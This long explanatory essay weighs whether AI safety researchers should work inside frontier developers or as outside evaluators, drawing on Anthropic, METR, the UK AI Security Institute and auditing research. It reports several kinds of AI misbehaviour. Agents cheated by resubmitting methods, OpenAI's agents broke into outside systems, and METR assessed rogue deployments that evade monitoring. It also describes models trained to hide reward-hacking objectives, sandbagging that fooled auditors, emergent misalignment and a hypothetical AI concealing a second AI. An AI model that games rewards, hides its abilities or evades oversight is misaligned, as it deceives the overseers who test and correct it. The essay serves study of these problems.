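For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held.

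They also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 in total, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. In a further experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

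Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is indirect because the humans, unlike the agents, could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably accounts for some of their lead. With more time and resources, researchers at frontier developers might have done better than these 28.

An independent group could do the same work without training a frontier model, although it would need a developer to sell it access to one. The target models in the main experiments were small ones that anyone can download, and the code is public. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

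One experiment required an unfinished version of a commercial model, which outsiders could not have used without Anthropic's permission. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat less capable model than Opus 4.8, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on an audit of the model's behaviour, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent.

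The study also covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a failure new to frontier models may have no test, which would leave the agents with no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even on measurable tasks, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a better score by chance.

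The experiment therefore shows that outsiders can do useful work on known failures. Anthropic's argument is still plausible for failures that no small model has yet shown, which are the ones the company worried about most in 2023.

### Putting methods to use

An organisation that trains its own models does not have to persuade anyone else to adopt its safety methods. In 2023 Anthropic added that getting new research into real systems quickly takes practical knowledge, which staff acquire by training and selling a model.

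Amodei (2026) made a broader version of the argument in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He concluded that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

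However, building a careful model makes only that model safer. Amodei noted that many organisations can build powerful AI, so Anthropic's plan also requires the others to behave differently.

### Influencing rivals and governments

Anthropic calls its answer a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the company tries to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that AI companies start to compete on safety. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan the same account in November 2026.

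In *Anthropic*, his online notes on the 2023 statement, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak complained that the statement did not explain why other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work. He also complained that it did not discuss the incentives the company's founders, funders and employees would have to go faster.

Rivals did respond in September 2026, when Amodei called in an essay for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of influence, though at that point Altman had only made a promise. He also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace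 of development for weeks, so the essay may not have been what changed his mind.

Anthropic has also tried to influence the law. In January 2026, SiliconANGLE quoted Amodei as saying that governments should begin by requiring every frontier company to be open about its safety practices. In June he complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to Outlook India, Anthropic's policy would let governments intervene when a company wants to deploy a system with significant risks.

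Governments have been harder to persuade than rival executives. Alberto reports in the newsletter commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown and China dismissed it as a Cold War tactic. An advocacy group could have made the same proposal, but Anthropic could also add a commitment about its own models that OpenAI could match.

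### If someone less careful would lead

Amodei also argues that refusing to build AI would not stop others from building it. In his September essay he wrote that refusing would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless. Shane Legg made a similar argument in 2008, when he said he would prefer the first AGI to come from people who had at least tried to make it safe.

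The argument has two factual premises. The first is that other developers would reach the same capabilities at about the same time without Anthropic. If Anthropic's presence makes them hurry, it has helped create the danger it cites as its reason for taking part. The second is that Anthropic remains more careful than they are. In 2023 the company said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. A critic claims in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would not advance frontier capabilities, and that it later did.

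Some safety researchers now reject the whole argument. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. He gave no number, and Nolan does not report how common the opinion is. Amodei still defends the race to the top, but since September he has said that investing in safety is not enough and that the industry must slow down.

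### Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Remmelt Ellen opposed even safety jobs at frontier developers. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), he argued that methods for inspecting or aligning a model also help a company turn it into a product, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for creating them. He added that visible safety work helps companies recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

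Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. It is the usual example of safety work that also improves a product, because it makes a model less likely to give harmful answers and more useful to customers. Anthropic argued in 2023 that RLHF was real safety research because later methods such as Constitutional AI depend on it. It added that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that developers have more reason to invest in safety when it improves their products.

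80,000 Hours, which advertises jobs at these companies, replied to Ellen that such a job, even outside safety, could be the best choice for some of its readers. Ellen quoted its earlier claim that much work that makes models more useful probably does not make them more dangerous, and asked for the evidence.

People who agree about the dangers of AI can still disagree about safety jobs at developers if they differ on how likely outsiders are to solve alignment. Suppose developers have a 20 per cent chance of solving it, outsiders have an independent 50 per cent chance, and a solution from either is enough. The chance that somebody succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5), or 60 per cent. Now suppose a new safety team raises the developers' chance to 21 per cent but also speeds up capabilities, which leaves outsiders less time and lowers their chance to 49 per cent. The total falls to about 59.7 per cent.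 If outsiders had started at 10 per cent and dropped to 9, the total would instead have risen slightly, from 28 to about 28.1 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the disagreement is about facts: how much safety work accelerates capabilities, and how likely outsiders are to succeed if they have more time. Ellen's objection to lending companies a good reputation is partly moral. One commenter replied that if a safety-minded candidate refused the job, the company would hire someone who cared less about safety. Ellen answered that organisations such as 80,000 Hours should jointly stop recommending these jobs, so that the companies lose a whole community's endorsement.

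### Could safety researchers stop the company?

Another objection is that a developer may be unable to stop even if its leaders agree with its safety researchers that it should. Training a frontier model costs a great deal, and investors pay for it because they expect better models to follow. If the developer pauses alone, customers may move to a rival and investors may put their money elsewhere.

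Anthropic's own documents give this objection some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus the company published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. By his account, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. He put its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, while the Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* puts its spending commitments at more than $500 billion.

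The directors and founders hold the legal power to stop. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people it affects. Trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and none of these arrangements gives safety researchers a veto.

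Anthropic replies that its leaders share the researchers' concerns, and that its mission and trustees protect them from pressure to make a profit. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down also addresses the objection, because a company loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too. A commenter on Ellen's post argued that safety-minded employees gradually change what a company believes. He thought managers would find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team.

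Only a company's behaviour can settle who is right. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell University, says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Developers have already faced commercial pressure to cut back on safety, with mixed results.

### Could outsiders write the instructions?

Some critics of frontier developers think that safety specialists can leave the training of models to others. If outsiders discovered and published a reliable way to align a model, any developer's engineers could follow it. The specialists would not have to improve anyone's products or depend on a company's goodwill.

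Chen and colleagues' experiment gives this idea some support. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. A second AI model compared the paper with the code and rejected the paper if it left out anything a reader would need to repeat the work. For known failures, then, researchers can write down a method in enough detail for strangers to use it.

Anthropic doubts that anyone can plan methods for more capable models so far in advance. It wrote in 2023 that researchers would have to develop these methods by repeated trial, and that this required working on the models from the inside. Defenders of safety jobs at developers add that someone in the company must understand alignment well enough to choose a method and apply it properly. A careless company might ignore even perfect instructions, as Karnofsky had said of reckless programmers, but it might also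 ignore the research that Anthropic publishes.

Whether outsiders can write such instructions depends largely on how well methods transfer from the models they can obtain to the next generation of frontier models. Even the larger models in Chen and colleagues' experiment were far smaller than the ones that worry Anthropic.

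## The view that safety organisations should advise and evaluate from outside

Ethicists, political campaigners and independent evaluators all want to influence AI developers without joining them. Ethicists argue that engineers have no special right to decide whose values a system serves. Campaigners want governments to force companies to behave well, because companies can ignore advice. Evaluators want to test models and tell the public what they find, which is hard to do as an employee.

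### Who decides what counts as safe

Ethicists reject Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to a bridge that everyone wants to stay up, arguing that people often disagree about what an AI system should do, and about how much harm is acceptable and to whom. Even if an engineer knows how to make a system do what its owner wants, that does not settle whose wishes should count, who suffers when the system fails, or whether anyone should build it at all.

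*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes this case from science and technology studies, the study of how technology and society shape each other. It starts from the idea that every technological system is political. On this view, developers cannot make a system safe for everyone it affects without open debate about values in which citizens keep taking part. Safety also means different things in different settings. One of the paper's examples is a dispute between the American Civil Liberties Union and Amazon's cloud computing division.

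In 2018 the ACLU reported that Amazon's face-recognition service had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police arrest photographs. Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 per cent, which was too low for police work. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but they cannot work out from those measurements how many innocent people the police should be allowed to stop in order to catch one more suspect. People whom the police often stop may give a different answer from the police department that buys the software.

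*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* proposes formal channels for dissent before, while and after developers commit to particular values. The early channel matters most if the question is whether a system should exist, because a company that has already paid for a product has a strong reason to ignore objections.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, applied similar reasoning to AI safety in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They wrote that large companies were apparently investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical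 approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Researchers who take this approach study a system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, a medical chatbot might pass every laboratory test and still hurt patients because a hospital has dismissed the staff who checked its advice.

Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* adds that safety engineers in other industries have long worked this way. The safety of Yudkowsky's escalator, for example, depends on the engineer's design, but also on whether the owner pays for maintenance and whether an inspector can close it.

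The ethicists have a good reply to the claim that they have nothing to contribute, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's claim that most of the difficulty is technical. Public consultation would not tell engineers how to get an extremely intelligent system to make two identical strawberries safely, which is his example of a task. But even if choosing an AI's values is only a tenth of the work, as Yudkowsky guessed, doing the rest would not entitle engineers to choose those values for everybody else.

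Lazar wants ethicists to work with engineers. After a workshop he helped organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his conclusion that people can best set goals such as safety by combining deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Similarly, Yudkowsky wished for AI researchers who had learned some philosophy. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* also finds considerable overlap in what the rival groups want from AI, although they have clashed over priorities and solutions.

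An auditor's verdict can depend on how safety is defined. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* contrasts the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with SB 1047, a later Californian bill. The blueprint treats discrimination and bias as safety problems and calls for audits by independent institutions. SB 1047 deals with catastrophes, such as an attack that causes mass casualties. An auditor using the bill's definition could therefore approve a system that one using the blueprint would reject.

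### Hibbard's case for politics

Advice on values changes nothing if a company ignores it, as some ethics boards have found. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, expected the owners of advanced AI to follow their own interests, and thought the Singularity Institute (SIAI) had made a basic mistake by neglecting politics. The institute had predicted that any rules Congress passed would be unworkable. It also thought they were unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, answered that history shows the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

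Hibbard expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs but not to control the results. Rich organisations would read their papers, hire them or buy their work, and a government might seize it. The most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion rather than on a $5,000 machine on a researcher's desk. The owners of those computers would decide what the AIs valued, and a company would choose profit while a government would choose political or military power. Hibbard therefore wanted a strong public movement to push governments into regulating AI. An agency would monitor development and enforce the rules, as governments already do for cars, household chemicals and pollution.

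Hibbard also thought the institute's guidelines were too vague to restrain anyone. They relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" and left the programmers, or the AI itself, to decide what these meant, so a company could define them to suit itself.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He saw no conflict for politics to settle, because anyone who could give an AI whatever values they chose could also give it values that represented humanity fairly, and fair methods were not hard to devise. The hard part was finding a design that worked, and people who argued about an AI's values without one were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

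He had little faith in rules either. He said he could not yet write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them from scratch. He also saw no chance of forcing a developer who opposed Friendly AI to create it. In his view, Hibbard's politics depended on six assumptions, and he rejected all of them:

- AI systems are powerful tools that serve their users' short-term goals.
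- An AI's power depends on how much computing its owner buys, and everyone has much the same theory to work from.
- AI systems improve gradually and at about the same rate, so no first AI leaps ahead by improving itself.
- Giving an AI whatever morality one likes is easy.
- Government officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe.
- Officials can understand some of the choices in a design that set builders against society, and these conflicts matter more than how competent the builders are.

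Yudkowsky worried about AI that could rapidly improve itself. He conceded that he might treat less capable programs as a matter of ordinary politics if officials could understand the disputed choices.

Later developments partly support each man. Several companies have improved their models over years, using similar methods and enormous amounts of computing, roughly as Hibbard assumed. He was also right that wealthy organisations would own the most powerful systems. But Yudkowsky was right to doubt the two assumptions that matter most to a regulator, because officials cannot tell from a model's design whether it is safe, and developers cannot reliably give a model the values they choose.

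Their exchange did not cover today's situation. Companies now control their models' behaviour well enough for people to argue over it, for instance over what a chatbot should say about politics, but they still cannot be sure that the models are safe. Yudkowsky's institute now appeals to governments too, but it asks for a halt rather than the supervision that Hibbard wanted.

### Too many researchers for each advocate?

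A public movement needs people to organise it and to talk to politicians. Some advocates complain that the AI safety field employs too few such people and produces more policy research than they can present. Dickens cites a ratio of three governance researchers to each governance advocate, which comes from an advocate's count of people working on AI policy in the United States.

The advocate counted staff listed on organisations' public websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as researcher, fellow or policy analyst as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the groups according to the work they managed or supported. This gave him 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He was confident that the true ratio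 was between three and four.

He left out technical alignment staff, government employees, and professors without a post at a research institute, policy institute or advocacy group. He also left out the ten people at his own advocacy organisation, because most of AI safety's institutional donors had refused to fund it and he expected its staff to need other jobs soon. Including those ten would lower the ratio to about 3.1. He had an obvious interest in the result, and readers cannot easily check his decisions because he did not publish the list. Still, small classification errors would not turn a ratio of three to one into an even split.

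He argued for changing the ratio of researchers to advocates because researchers support advocates much as surveyors support builders. A surveyor who makes 1,000 builders slightly more efficient is worth employing, but a firm with one builder and five surveyors should ask one of the surveyors to learn carpentry. A policy paper changes no law until somebody persuades a legislator, so he wanted many researchers to become advocates. Researchers do some advocacy themselves, but he reckoned that even if all of them gave it a tenth of their time, at half the effectiveness of a full-time advocate, the ratio would still be almost three to one.

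This argument assumes that people in the field already know what advocates should ask for. A law that requires safety tests is little use if nobody can perform them properly. In early 2024 Chris Painter, then policy director at METR, told TIME that the tests were not ready, although governments and companies were already planning to rely on them.

### Why Beth Barnes left OpenAI

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, decided to leave OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years working there on safety and forecasting. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop tests for AI models. She had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. She said she was not good at office politics, and she thought she would be more comfortable and more effective arguing for safety from outside. She started the project alone, inside the Alignment Research Center, as ARC Evals. It became a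 separate organisation called METR in December 2023.

METR first investigated whether a model could earn money, acquire computing power and use it to make more copies of itself. A model that fails such a test may succeed when somebody finds a better way to use it, so METR's researchers gave each model as many advantages as they could. They looked for the prompts that worked best, supplied software tools and trained the model further in skills it would need, such as searching many files for relevant information. If the model still came nowhere near succeeding, they could be fairly confident that it would not do these things on its own after release.

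In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Barnes said that people who joined developers to change their colleagues' beliefs had a poor record, and that many had given up and left. She gave no figures, and an outsider would probably hear more about those who left than about those who succeeded quietly.

She did see good reasons for some people to work at a developer. They might have a talent for institutional politics, want to put safety methods into its products, or be willing to report serious misconduct. Outside evaluators and regulators rely on people who would report misconduct for some assurance that a company is not lying to them.

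### What an evaluator can do that an employee cannot

An outside evaluator can investigate the same questions at several companies, while an employee usually sees the unreleased models of only one. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was given access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security and monitoring.

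No employee of one developer could have written that report about its rivals. But METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it took care not to invite comparisons between them, so readers could not tell from the report which company was safest.

Evaluators can also speak publicly without an employer's permission. METR's *Updates* page includes written testimony that Painter, by then METR's president, gave the US Senate in September 2026. He discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

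METR did not have this freedom in all its earlier work. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that it had worked for developers under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authorisation to tell anyone if it found something alarming. She did not think anything METR had done up to then amounted to meaningful oversight. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* likewise describes its first evaluations as informal pilots. In 2026 the four companies had no right to approve the *Frontier Risk Report*, but they could withhold private information.

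Barnes had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI. She later said that, according to legal advice, it was unlikely to be enforceable. She sold her shares in the company to avoid a conflict of interest.

METR does not train frontier models, so it has no product to protect and does not add a competitor to the race between developers. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. METR is not fully independent, because it accepts a large amount of free use of the companies' models, which it discloses and which a developer could withdraw.

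### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government turned the taskforce that Lazar and Nelson mentioned into what is now the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its *About* page, the institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

The institute's researchers test leading models before and after release. They study how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and whether it can copy itself or manipulate people. They also released Inspect, a set of testing tools that anyone can use and extend. The institute reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, a connection that few charities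 could match.

It also funds other people's alignment research. Its main grant programme, the Alignment Project, offers researchers up to £1 million, along with computing power and help from the institute's specialists. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million and was supporting 60 projects in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026).

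About £5.6 million of that came from OpenAI, and Microsoft also contributed, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A leading developer is therefore paying for roughly a fifth of a grant programme run by an institute that tests leading developers' models. The money goes to a project for outside researchers and is small beside the institute's annual budget, but METR would not accept it, though METR does accept money from the institute.

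The institute describes its early access to models as part of its collaboration with companies. It does not claim legal power to demand a model or prevent a release, so it is an adviser even though it is part of a government.

Two American experts, Arnold and Llerena, want investigators to have more power than that. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack on Hugging Face had done so with OpenAI's consent. No government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. They proposed a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, and could call on outside experts such as METR. That would give Hibbard's agency some of the technical skill that Yudkowsky thought officials lacked. METR already has a contract to help regulators at the European AI Office assess the risk that people lose control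 of AI.

### Evaluators who build

Evaluators advise developers, but they also spend much of their time building. METR's staff design tasks for models and develop methods for getting the best performance out of those models. In 2026 they also attacked developers' agent-monitoring systems to find weaknesses. The UK institute does its own research on safeguards, alignment and control. Neither organisation trains frontier models for sale, but much of their engineers' work is similar to that of a safety team at Anthropic.

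Some of this work carries the risk that Ellen saw in safety research at developers. A researcher who trains a model further to find out how dangerous it could become makes that copy more capable, and the software that helps it through a test may also help it with other tasks. Evaluators can withhold the most sensitive methods, but that makes it harder for other researchers to check their results.

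Barnes told 80,000 Hours that most research on alignment and interpretability would be better done outside the companies that develop AI. Outsiders can share results more easily, and a company may adopt a method more readily if it does not come from a competitor. Security rules inside companies slow down experiments. Outsiders could also work on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone could download. Barnes and her interviewer considered it close to the best private models.

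Barnes's argument contradicts Anthropic's claim that safety researchers need to work on frontier models inside a developer. She reasoned that if this year's model makes research far more productive than last year's did, next year's will probably do the same. Most of the valuable research would then happen later, and people should prepare for it or try to gain more time for it. She made an exception for putting safety methods into a company's products, which somebody inside has to do. Her argument is also weaker if developers keep far more capable models in house than outsiders can obtain.

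### Whether the field needs more independent organisations

Supporters of new organisations say many capable people want to work on AI safety but cannot find jobs in the field. The founder of one new evaluation group guessed that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute as existing organisations had room for. He based the lower figure on people who would be useful within a month, and the upper one on people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He suggested that donors give small teams $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year's work. If a team failed, its members would have learned something and could apply elsewhere.

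His evidence came mostly from his own hiring and from conversations with others who were hiring, and he acknowledged he was biased because he had just started an organisation. He made the guess when the field was much smaller, so it is a poor guide to how many people are looking for work now.

The main objection is that new groups may draw talented people away from developers, where they could make frontier models safer directly. The founder replied that employees of a small group are free to leave and that developers can offer more money, status, computing power and mentoring. Barnes thinks these advantages already draw too many people to the companies. But the *Careers* page of METR, an independent organisation, now advertises base salaries competitive with those of the leading developers.

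The objection has more force for experienced researchers than for newcomers. Developers lose nothing when a graduate they have all rejected joins a new group. But a new group also needs people who can choose a research programme and supervise others, and developers want them too. Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined the UK institute, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barnes wants at least a few people who care about safety to stay at each developer, where they can run basic tests and watch for serious misconduct.

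## Whether people who did not design a system can make it safe or judge it

Evaluators and independent researchers usually start work on a model after its developer has made the main decisions about it. A central disagreement in the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy was over how much they can still do at that point. The participants included Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. All five participants accepted the summary of their disagreements that MIRI (2014) published.

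### The sliding scale

Yudkowsky had little hope of adding safety to a powerful system that others had already built. In the transcript from Open Philanthropy, Steinhardt answered that the more technical research people do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Building it in from the beginning requires the least research but much more outreach.

On Steinhardt's scale, research and persuasion can partly replace each other. An outside organisation with excellent methods can apply them to an almost finished system, but one with crude methods has to persuade the designers early. If Yudkowsky is right, an organisation that arrives late will achieve little even with good methods, unless the designers shared its concern all along.

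Amodei asked at what level of a system its goals begin to matter. He imagined an AI built from 80 modules and doubted that a module for recognising objects would be dangerous just because nobody had designed it with safety in mind. If he was right, outsiders could supply or check many of the modules, and safety specialists could concentrate on the few that set goals. Yudkowsky accepted this for most perception modules, but not for modules that choose actions or change the system's own code.

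They also disagreed about what tests can prove. Yudkowsky said that if a thousand draws from a barrel had gone well, he would trust the next draw from the same barrel, but he considered an AI that had become far more intelligent since its tests to be a different barrel. He doubted that statistical testing could justify even 90 per cent confidence in such a system. Steinhardt replied that the world changes all the time, so an AI that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that safety and competence might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but thought an AI could work without being safe.

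Yudkowsky and Amodei came closest to agreeing that the matter depended on whether people could understand an AI's internal workings. Yudkowsky said that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, this would be the reason. He gave the example of an AI that designs a facility for making proteins to cure malaria and hides a small second AI inside the design. Amodei expected inspectors to notice, because the first AI's forecasts would differ depending on whether the second one was there. Yudkowsky answered that the first AI might label it a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" in the plans and explain it in terms too difficult for anyone to follow. An inspector with complete access could then read everything and still miss the danger.

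### Adding safety after pretraining

Developers now work in roughly the order that Steinhardt thought possible. They do most of the alignment training (post-training) after the network has learned to predict text (pretraining). Amodei's question has no clear answer for these models, because a language model has no separate module for its goals. Post-training adjusts the same network that learned about the world during pretraining.

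People who did not design a model can change its habits after its developer has finished it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B new habits by training it further. In one version of their method, they used 6,000 conversations, half of which showed a particular habit, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Every model they made showed its habit more strongly than the original Llama did, but adding a bad habit is much easier than making sure that a model has none.

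Outsiders have also invented training methods that developers went on to use. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University published Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a simpler way to do the job of RLHF. In the usual form of RLHF, a developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and then trains the main model to score well with it. DPO needs no second model. It works directly on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred, and adjusts the main model to reduce this quantity:

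−log σ(β × [log(p₁/q₁) − log(p₂/q₂)])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities it gave them before this training began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The quantity shrinks as p₁/q₁ grows relative to p₂/q₂. Meta used DPO to train its Llama 3 models, which DPO's inventors had no part in designing. But DPO, like RLHF, can reward flattery.

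A more recent method, inoculation prompting, came partly from inside a developer, since one of its inventors, Samuel Marks, works at Anthropic. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wanted to stop models from learning bad habits from flawed training examples, such as code that passes the supplied tests but fails on any other input. They rewrote the training prompts to ask for that kind of code, which made the trained model less likely to write such code when nobody had asked for it. They also found that a prompt works better as an inoculation if it strongly brings out the bad habit before training, which helps developers choose one.

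Training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Inoculation can leave some of this misbehaviour in place. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that were trained on insecure code with a prompt telling each copy it was a malicious, evil assistant. The copies still gave misaligned answers under some other opening instructions, including a harmless one. Neither the original model nor copies trained on secure code did so. An outside tester who did not try those instructions could have concluded that the inoculation had worked.

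If Yudkowsky's reasoning applied to current models, adding the safeguard earlier should help. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a small test of this. The researchers moved a form of inoculation to midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and later trained the models on risky advice. In one version, 21 per cent of answers on that kind of advice were misaligned, compared with 49 per cent without inoculation. On other subjects, the rate was 17 per cent instead of 41. But ordinary inoculation, added later, did better on risky advice and about equally well on other subjects.

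Steinhardt's scale fits these results fairly well. People who did not design a model can invent late methods that reduce its known faults, sometimes as much as earlier methods do. None of these late methods removes a fault so thoroughly that outsiders could stop looking for it.

### Why current models do not settle the argument

Yudkowsky's claim was about far more powerful systems. He told Amodei in 2013 that he was broadly comfortable with the statistical learning of the time, but that the same algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon would worry him much more. The models in the inoculation experiments did not rewrite their own code, so even a perfect result would not have addressed his main fear.

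He also said he would be more optimistic if there were a series of gradually worsening AI disasters that people could plot on a chart, but he did not expect one. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and into Australian government websites. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions both incidents as reasons for the growing interest in independent audits. The incidents are roughly the kind of warning he had in mind, and outsiders can learn from them, but they do not show that the problems will keep growing gradually.

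### Looking for planted faults

An outsider who cannot repair a model may still be able to judge it. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which some people plant a fault in a model and others, who do not know what it is, try to find it. The result depends partly on what the auditors can see. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine its weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Grey-box access lies in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to materials such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. It reports that outsiders often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

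*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that black-box auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on how well they choose those inputs.

The best-known auditing game appeared in March 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue, and conceal, the objective of exploiting flaws in the measure used to reward it. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model did not.

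This is good evidence that people who did not train a model can discover something it conceals. It is weaker evidence that inside access helps, because the game used only one model and only one team lacked that access, and that team may have been less skilful or less lucky. The game also cannot show how much of the advantage came from the weights and how much from the training data.

Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A developer that believed the test result might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and the other, of three or four people, judged them. Two of the models were sandbagging.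 The other three were not, but the first team could give them odd habits to confuse the auditors.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagged the three models that were not sandbagging. In a second round, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still misjudged three of the five models, which is worse than chance.

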